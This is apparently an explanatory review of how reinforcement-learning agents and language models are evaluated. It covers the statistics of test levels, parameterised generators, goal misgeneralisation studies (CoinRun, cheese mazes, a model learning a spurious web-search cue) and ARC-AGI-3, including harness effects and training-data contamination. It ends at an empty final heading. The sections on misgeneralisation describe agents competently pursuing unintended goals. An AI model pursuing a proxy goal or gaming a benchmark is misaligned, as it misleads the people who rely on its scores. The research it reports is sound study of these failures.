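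If the tester wants to measure success on levels with one-way doors to a standard error of 3 points, the required number of such levels is

n = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 278

Only one random level in 50 has a one-way door, so the tester would have to generate about 13,900 levels to get 278 with one-way doors. For a 95% margin of error of 3 points, the tester would need about 1,070 levels with one-way doors, which means generating about 53,400 in all. In a parameterised environment, the tester can specify one-way doors and generate only the 278 levels needed.

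Even 13,900 random levels are of no use for this purpose unless the tester knows which ones have one-way doors. With that knowledge, the original 1,000 levels might have been enough to warn of a problem. About 20 of them would have had a one-way door, and the success rate on those 20 would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a drop of 30 points would probably be noticeable. The missing labels therefore matter more than the small sample in this example. Some researchers try to add labels after generating the levels.

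### Variation between training runs

The standard error in this example reflects only the random draw of test levels. Training is also random, so if researchers train the same algorithm again with different initial weights, they get a different agent, which may be better or worse. The word "seed" is used both for the number that starts a training run and for the number that generates a level, so the two are easy to confuse.

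Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these sources separately. In his task, an agent with a limited view had to pick up a red ball on a small grid within 32 steps. He trained two kinds of network 30 times each, one with memory and one without, and tested every agent on the same 64 levels, replaying each level three times. With n training runs, m levels and r plays of each level, the variance of the average score is

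Var = V_run/n + V_level/m + V_run×level/(nm) + V_chance/(nmr)

V_run reflects differences between training runs, and V_level reflects differences in difficulty between levels. V_run×level reflects the tendency of different runs to do poorly on different levels, and V_chance reflects randomness in the agent's actions.

For the network without memory, V_level was 0.0911 and V_run only 0.0032. With 64 levels, the V_level term alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points for a claim about new levels, and more training runs cannot reduce it. A 5-point margin would have required at least 140 levels, even with unlimited runs.

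When two algorithms are compared on the same levels, an easy or hard set of levels affects both and largely cancels out. In the ball-finding task, variation between runs was then the main obstacle. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a true difference of 10 points would take 11 pairs of runs, and a difference of 5 points would take 43. Replaying the levels three times reduced the 43 only to 36. These numbers come from one small task and should not serve as a general rule.

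Running the experiment more times also did not explain the result. In the first experiment, the network with memory led by 25 points, and 30 runs left little doubt that the lead was real. Reveron-Fonseca then trained a larger network without memory and told it how many steps had passed. On 64 new levels it scored 91.7%, compared with 95.0% for the network with memory and 65.1% for a similar network without the step count. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from keeping track of time, rather than from the more obvious source, remembering what the network had seen. He found this by changing one input and holding the rest nearly constant. A parameterised environment lets a tester do the same with levels.

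Many published comparisons use very few runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 training seeds on each of eight environments and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds were too few to tell which method was best.

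In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) give the standard advice for researchers who can do only 3 to 10 runs, which is to report a confidence interval instead of a single average. To calculate one for Procgen, a researcher with 10 runs per game draws 10 of those runs at random for each game, allowing repeats, and works out the overall score. The researcher does this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval. Fixing the training seeds does not replace the interval, because it does not show how the algorithm would perform with other seeds.

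They applied these methods to published Procgen results, with 10 runs per game. For each algorithm that its creators had described as an improvement over another, they estimated the chance that it would score higher on a randomly chosen game. For several of these algorithms the chance was only 50 to 70%, and for one it was 40 to 50%.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) warn in *Position* that intervals of this kind are often too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem with three runs. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all scores and averages the rest. This stops a few freak results from dominating, but the measure needs care in tests of generalisation because it can also drop the games that an agent cannot play at all. They recommend showing the full distribution of scores as well, which would reveal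 such failures.

### When broad random testing is the better choice

Random levels give an unbiased estimate of an agent's average performance. If the agent will face situations drawn at random from the same distribution, this average is often what its users most need to know. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends medical treatment, where each patient is a new context. A random sample of patients is a natural test of how well the system works overall, because a clinic does not choose its patients to isolate one factor. A rare group of patients could still fare badly without much effect on the average, as with the one-way doors.

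This defence depends on the generator matching the situations that the agent will face. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011), which argues for random testing, gives the example of a helicopter that must hover in an unknown wind. If the designers know only roughly what winds are typical, an agent can excel in the simulated winds and fail in real ones. The paper proposes keeping the generator secret and giving developers only a fixed set of sample environments. This is practical in a competition with a neutral organiser, but much less so for comparing algorithms over many years.

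Random testing also makes it harder to choose a test that favours a particular method. Whiteson and colleagues point out that someone could program the best policy for a well-known benchmark into an algorithm and beat every rival that has to learn. Drawing a new environment for each trial prevents this. With adjustable factors, a researcher whose method copes well with changes in gravity could similarly favour it by testing gravity and leaving out friction. Even honest choices affect the results. Packer and colleagues, for example, set their ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default physics would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

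Random sampling prevents researchers from picking convenient levels once the generator exists, but they can still write a generator that favours their method. Whiteson and colleagues tested a learning method that adapts to the range of its sensor readings. They tuned it on 25 random environments and tested it on 100 new ones, where it clearly beat a version with a fixed range. They acknowledge that they designed the distribution of environments to favour the adaptive method.

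Researchers who use adjustable factors can also protect themselves by committing to their tests in advance. Reveron-Fonseca wrote down his main comparisons and how large a difference would count before he trained the agents for his second experiment. He also committed to his analysis before opening the final set of levels.

### Random levels with adjustable factors

A tester can have all of these advantages and still control the factors. Kirk and colleagues list 55 environments for testing generalisation, and 21 of them generate levels from a seed. In 11 of those, including Procgen, the seed is the only context. The other 10 combine seeds with factors that the researcher can set. The survey's criticism therefore applies in full to a fifth of the environments, though these include some of the best known.

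Kirk and colleagues recommend the combined approach for future environments. They accept that some random generation is necessary because people could not otherwise produce enough different layouts. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, a program generates the floor plans while the researcher controls the visual style and, to some extent, the complexity of the layout. MiniHack gives researchers more control, letting them describe a level in as much detail as they like and leave the rest to chance. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues also favour generators whose parameters explicitly describe the variations an agent should be able to handle.

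A tester with such a generator can still sample levels at random to estimate the overall average. To investigate one-way doors, they can request 278 levels that have them and 278 that don't, and leave the walls, enemies and colours to the seed in both groups.

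## Can an agent pass generated levels with the wrong goal?

An agent can pass a test on held-out generated levels, with a generalisation gap of zero, while pursuing the wrong goal. If the exit of every generated maze is in the top-right corner, an agent that heads for the corner does as well as one that looks for the exit, both on the training levels and on any held-out levels from the same generator. Pursuing the wrong goal may not affect the average score at all, whereas mishandling a one-way door that appears in 2% of levels would lower it slightly.

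In symbols, let R be the reward that the designers intend and R′ a reward for something else, and let J_R(π, c) be the expected return of policy π on level c under reward R. Suppose that

J_R(π, c) = J_R′(π, c) for every policy π and every context c in C

In that case, no choice of training and test contexts from C can distinguish the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result under a weaker condition. If two goals have the same optimal policies in all the training conditions but differ sharply elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

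### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, which its designers built to measure overfitting to training levels, the coin always lies at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then changed the generator to put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

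Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers intended. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent stops doing anything sensible. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner and kept losing points. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so the agent need not represent a goal internally.

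An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so the moved-coin test needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right. With so many levels, the difference cannot be due to chance in which levels were drawn, but the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava can explain it. The researchers also watched the agent jump repeatedly against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

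Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

"Go to the end" was ambiguous, since the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But PPO also trains a "critic" to estimate how much reward is still to come, and its estimate was highest just before the wall. Seeing a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy and its critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same levels.

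### Mazes, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments of this type in modified Procgen mazes:

| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Find the yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
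| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the cheese task, the researchers also placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. Varying a factor a little during training may therefore not be enough to stop agents from relying on it.

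The gem result is less clearly a mistake, because the training levels gave the agent no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered. Its preference for yellow is a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

A single policy can also switch between the right goal and the wrong one. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze agents, which was trained with the cheese always within the 5×5 squares at the top right. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, the agent went to the cheese roughly 71% of the time. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, a pattern that an average over random mazes would not have shown.

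### Why the test had to change one factor

Langosco and colleagues moved only the coin, and the agents still ran the levels competently, so lost skill is not a plausible explanation for a low score. If they had also added new monsters and artwork, a low score could have meant that the agents could no longer cope with the game.

Testing the agent on more seeds from the original generator could not have shown which goal it had learned, because every seed puts the coin at the end of the level. Even testing on every seed would only have given its exact average score. Procgen has no setting for the coin's position, so the researchers had to rewrite the level generator.

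The variety that Procgen does provide may even be necessary for this failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent trained on too few kinds of level tends to memorise sequences of actions, which fail in new situations. Such an agent lacks the robust skills it would need to pursue the wrong goal competently.

### Shortcuts in the image

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe a visual counterpart, in which the agent relies on irrelevant parts of the image that happen to correlate with progress. They trained agents on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving horizontally through the level, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the score and timer display and background objects such as clouds.

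An agent that could see only the score and timer still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the score and timer with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The standard deviation between training runs was 40. The score and timer were therefore one cause of poor generalisation, though the modest gains suggest they were not the only one.

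To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues write the agent's observation in state s of level c as

o = h(f(s), g_c(s))

The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of the character and monsters. The function g_c produces features that depend on the level, such as background texture, and h combines the two. In a single training level, an agent may do equally well by relying on f, g_c or both, but only what it learned from f carries over to new levels. The researchers built control tasks in which a seed changed only g_c. The physics and rewards stayed the same, so any drop in performance on new levels had to come from what the agent observed.

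A shortcut based on g_c stops working when the level changes, so testing on held-out seeds can reveal a drop in score, but not its cause. CoinRun's shortcut works on every seed, so the score doesn't drop on held-out seeds.

### How many levels must separate the goals?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when a few training levels separate the right goal from the wrong one. They call such levels "distinguishing". In a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, a distinguishing level has it somewhere else, so going to the corner is no longer the best policy.

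Their first theorem explains why including a small share of distinguishing levels may not help. Let α be that share, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training usually stops short of the optimum by some small amount ε. If α ≤ ε, an agent with the wrong goal can count as adequately trained. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average, which is acceptable if training only gets within 0.02 of the best average.

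The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. The regret of a policy on level c is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return:

Regret(π, c) = max_π′ J(π′, c) − J(π, c)

If the best return in a maze is 0.9 and an agent that runs to the empty corner gets 0, its regret is 0.9. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary to search for levels where the agent's regret is high, while the agent learns to reduce it. In theory, if the agent can see which level it is in, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. An agent within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of the available levels, including a mixture of only distinguishing levels.

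The researchers tested this in three generated grid worlds: the cheese-and-corner maze, a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels succeeded only when the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so no single percentage is known to be safe for every environment.

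In one test, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting place the same and moved only the cheese, to 122 different squares. Agents trained with the more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels in training, found the cheese in more of those squares.

Regret is hard to estimate in practice because the best achievable return is usually unknown. The strongest method, ACCEL, keeps a store of high-regret levels and edits them to make new ones. When a separate program calculated the best return exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds, even with only 1 distinguishing level in 100,000. When ACCEL instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Agents rarely got a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so their regret there looked smaller than it was.

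Regret-based training also needs levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. If the original generator makes none, ACCEL can help only if its edits can create some. The reward must be correct on those unusual levels. Unlike the moved-coin test, however, regret-based training does not require anyone to know the wrong goal in advance.

### Predicting and detecting wrong goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained 108 agents in generated mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. They tested the agents with 24 objects, including some with new colours and shapes, and placed each of the 276 possible pairs in mazes for 100 episodes.

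The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. The agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line was also a convolutional network trained with PPO, but it favoured colour over shape, so a tester cannot assume that agents will always favour the same feature.

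Brown and Young also used a larger set of 298 agents to build a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the preferences of agents with two. These results all come from one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run for each history.

Studies of agents' internal states have had mixed results. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in their maze network that tracked the cheese, and they could often send the agent to a different part of the maze by changing a single internal value. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask for help asked only after making mistakes. Further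 investigation suggested that the agent did not represent the coin internally at all, so its internal state would give little sign that the coin had moved.

Saliency maps showed that the Sonic agent relied on the scoreboard, but they can also be falsely reassuring. Blüml and colleagues note that in Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible even though the agent is using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Decision-tree policies are easier to check. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained one in a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree's rules were sufficient for that layout but were clearly not a general method for finding the goal.

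The one-change test also works for language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. In one version, every factual question carried an irrelevant label that looked like a reference to a web index. They then gave the model new mathematics problems with and without the label. On a set of school-level problems, the search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a test that marked only the answers would have shown little difference.

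The model developed this kind of shortcut only for web search, which it had learned to use well, and not for running code, where it had made little progress. This fits the view that competence comes before goal misgeneralisation. Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by having a second language model judge each use of a tool and penalising the unnecessary ones. The judge could do this without knowing about the label, but the researchers had to realise that they should check tool choice.

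### Regularities that nobody thought to break

A controlled test can distinguish only between goals that its designers thought of. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might also explain what their agents did. They could rule out "go to the wall" for the CoinRun policy only because they had thought of it and built a wall that the agent could pass through.

Some regularities in training are hard to recognise as factors to vary. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in 25-step episodes. Monsters were almost always present, so picking up shields was usually wise. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Training with 100-step episodes fixed the problem. A tester who varied the map, the monsters' starting positions and the number of apples, but kept the episodes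 at 25 steps, would probably have missed the problem.

Regret-based training and automated searches for failures reduce the need to guess, but they can find only levels that the generator or its editing tools can produce. Testing every combination of features by hand quickly becomes impractical. Brown and Young needed 276 pairs for objects that differed only in colour and shape. Passing the moved-coin test shows only that an agent does not depend on the coin's position. If the coin is the only yellow object in every level, the agent may have learned to go to anything yellow.

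## What do hand-built benchmarks do better, and where do they fail?

Hand-built levels let a designer test one chosen ability or pose a problem that no existing generator would produce. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues had to rewrite CoinRun's level generator to move the coin. But hand-built benchmarks have few levels, which become less useful once developers have seen them, and their scores measure performance only on those levels.

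### One ability per task

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), usually called bsuite, is a set of tiny tasks, each designed to test an ability such as exploration or memory. Deep Sea tests exploration on a grid of N×N squares. The agent starts at the top left, drops one row per step and chooses only whether to go left or right. The one large reward is in the bottom right corner, but each step to the right carries a small penalty, so an agent that follows its early rewards learns to go left. An agent that moves at random reaches the corner about once in 2ᴺ episodes, or once in 1,024 for N = 10 and about a million for N = 20. The rules stay the same as N grows, so the size at which an agent stops finding the reward measures how well it explores.

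Animal-AI (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) takes its tests from research on animal cognition. The agent searches a 3D arena for food. In one kind of test, the food rolls behind a wall and the agent has to look for it there. If the agent fails this test but reaches the same food when the food stays in view, it probably failed because it does not keep track of hidden objects.

### The 135 games of ARC-AGI-3

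ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests a much broader ability, which is how efficiently an agent can learn an unfamiliar game. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how an in-house studio made the games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the grid changes only when the player acts, so reflexes do not matter. The designers avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as gravity and the persistence of objects.

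About ten members of the public try each game, and the game qualifies only if at least two of them finish every level on their first encounter. Software also plays each level at random and should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the opening level, which is a tutorial.

The two-person rule guarantees that a game can be finished, but not that it is easy. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. All 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The rule can also let hard games through by luck. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten players will finish it.

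To keep the games different from one another, the designers ask whether a single program could play two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs placed end to end. In symbols, they consider games A and B too similar if

L(A and B) ≤ ½ × [L(A) + L(B)]

where L is the length of a program that solves the game or games in brackets. If the separate programs are 400 lines each, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer would count against the pair. This is a lenient test. A program that plays both games cannot be shorter than the shortest program for either one, so with perfectly concise programs the rule would reject a pair only if one program played both games with nothing added. Real programs contain slack, so in practice it may reject somewhat more.

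The designers also treat a game as an "anti-pattern" if it has one mechanic and only grows in size or difficulty. They give little explicit argument for this, though they want difficulty to come from combining what a player learned on earlier levels. Their account of the earlier static puzzle sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, suggests a further reason. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. If these puzzles cover the range of possible tests densely enough, the model barely has to adapt to anything new in the test. One mechanic at many sizes would be especially easy to cover this way.

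François Chollet, who created the series, made a more direct case against generated tasks in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). If one master program writes every task in a test, working out that program is enough to solve them all, and the program is probably simple, since a person had to write it. He thought that handmade tasks would be more varied and less likely to share an unforeseen shortcut. The position of CoinRun's coin is one such shortcut. His argument is weaker when the tester has a narrow question. Deep Sea can show where exploration breaks down because it is a single mechanic that grows, while ARC-AGI-3 offers no comparable curve.

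### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 rewards agents for solving levels in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human figure. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text sets the maximum at 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score for the game is

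E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

An agent that completes the first four levels of a six-level game scores 10/21, or 48%, if it uses as many actions as a human, and 12% if it uses twice as many. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move.

The baseline for each level is the median player among those who completed it. It used to be the second-best player, but ARC Prize found a level where an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. The median excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

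### Public games and private games

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private. ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used in the foundation's annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics.

They did this because they had found what they considered strong evidence that a model's training had included plenty of ARC data. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are the correct ARC codes, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours. Keeping the test puzzles secret had not been enough, because they resembled the published ones too closely.

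A score on the public games therefore proves little on its own. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human solutions. Its official leaderboard excludes public scores, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists separately as self-reported. The public and semi-private sets also differ in difficulty. Under the same official test conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set.

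News reports sometimes mix results from the public games with official scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared a score of 38.3% for Sol with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the public games and a different test setup, while Opus 5's was its official score.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Language models play ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the software that handles a model's memory, tools and actions during a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two kinds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

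At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the best verified score had risen to 7.78%, and Opus 5 then scored roughly four times that. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first score of 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives that model's score on the Standard harness and the figures for its rivals.

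| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

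The competition has its own rules, and its entries must run offline. The research group Tufa Labs won it in 2026 with 72.56%, which should not be compared directly with the other scores.

### How much of the score comes from the harness

OpenAI examined the official harness because it could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, played simple puzzle games so badly. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so about 42 grids would reach that limit.

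OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra are a cleaner comparison because one model played the semi-private games in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort the Provider Adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, and at medium effort from 38.6% to 98.4%. It also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from about $26,000 to $17,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its maximum-effort score in the Standard harness.

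The harness can affect scores more than the choice among current models. On the Standard harness, the scores of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon span 31 points. Switching harness changed Argon's score by 48 points and cut GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Argon from 20.5 points to 2.5. The model still matters a great deal across generations, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness. A widely shared comparison of 7.8% for Sol with 99.9% for Astra, which TNW had repeated, combined the effects of a new model and a new harness.

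ARC Prize wanted a plain harness so that it could compare models on equal terms, and it worried that an elaborate one would measure the ingenuity of its human designers. Results supported this concern when researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is a different sort of help, because human testers can remember what they were thinking one move ago, while a model in the Standard harness cannot. Chollet now makes roughly this distinction, The Decoder reports. He accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, provided that the settings and costs are published, but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark.

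NVIDIA's result is harder to interpret. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a coding agent with long-term memory and a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls. The combination completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. ARC Prize had measured about 30% for Opus 5. NVIDIA presented both figures in its announcement but warned that they are not a controlled comparison. The games, the reasoning effort and nearly everything about the setup differed. Zeng and colleagues report about 99% on the public games with their own harness, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program and plans inside it. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second, usually stronger setup and kept the better result, which can raise the total but never lower it.

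### Testing whether the grid was the obstacle

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 might mean that a model cannot discover rules, or that it has trouble making sense of 4,096 coloured squares. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations with *DiG-bench*, a set of 70 hand-built text games. The player sees a short string of characters, often a single line, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. For each game, at least one person won at the first attempt.

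They also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into this text format. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed, so it could evidently work out their rules. It had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games at launch.

This does not quite prove that the grid was the cause. The test covered only five games, and the translation may have changed more than the appearance. Short strings take up little memory, and the basic harness in DiG-bench lets models keep their reasoning between turns, both of which would help even if the grid were perfectly clear. The ARC-AGI-3 designers also concluded from the Duke result that perceiving the grid was not the limiting factor, and NVIDIA's system got its 100% score while reading every grid as plain text. These results do not justify blaming either perception or memory alone, because no experiment has varied them separately on the same games.

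In a second DiG-bench experiment, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and goal, with no advice on strategy, and changed nothing else. The model beat 69 of the 70 games with the description and 18 without it, so the main difficulty was finding out the rules, rather than planning or remembering a long series of moves. Testers can run this check only if somebody knows the rules of every level well enough to write them down, which is an advantage of building levels by hand.

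DiG-bench also suggests that a more elaborate harness does not always improve results. On its two hardest tiers, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better in full agent software than in the basic harness. Opus 5 also did no better in Prime Agent, a system that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Perhaps agent software helps most where the basic harness discards something the model needs. Most of these results come from a single run per game, so they could easily miss small differences.

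### What 55 games cannot show

Each semi-private game counts for 1.8 points of the total score. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by 7.6 points on the Standard harness, or about four games. To find out whether the difference persists on other games, ARC Prize would have to commission new ones and test them on people.

Even then, it is unclear what the larger set would represent, since the ARC-AGI-3 games are those that a small studio devised and about ten people in San Francisco could handle. A score of 70.3% describes performance on those games, and supports a broader claim only as far as one trusts the designers' judgement about which games matter. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, so the public set is not a sample of the private set either.

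Designers also have blind spots. All 135 games share one grid size, one small set of controls and a world that changes only when the player acts, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent depends on any of these. A 2025 preview contest exposed a different gap, as the winning entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games largely by searching for a winning combination, after training a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. The effect of discarded reasoning became known only after a developer studied its own model's poor results.

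A fixed set also becomes a weaker test of generalisation over time, because developers can train on the public levels, tune a harness to them, or generate many similar ones. Secrecy slows this down, but every official test of a commercial model sends the semi-private games to a company's servers. In DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro won similar shares of the 21 public and 49 private games, so if later models do much better on the public ones, exposure will be a likely explanation. Such a gap would be harder to interpret in ARC-AGI-3, where the public games were easier from the start.

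A benchmark also becomes less useful as agents master it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and the leading models now have almost no room to improve when run with the Provider Adapter. The designers have no difficulty setting they can raise. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

### Cheaper levels from coding agents

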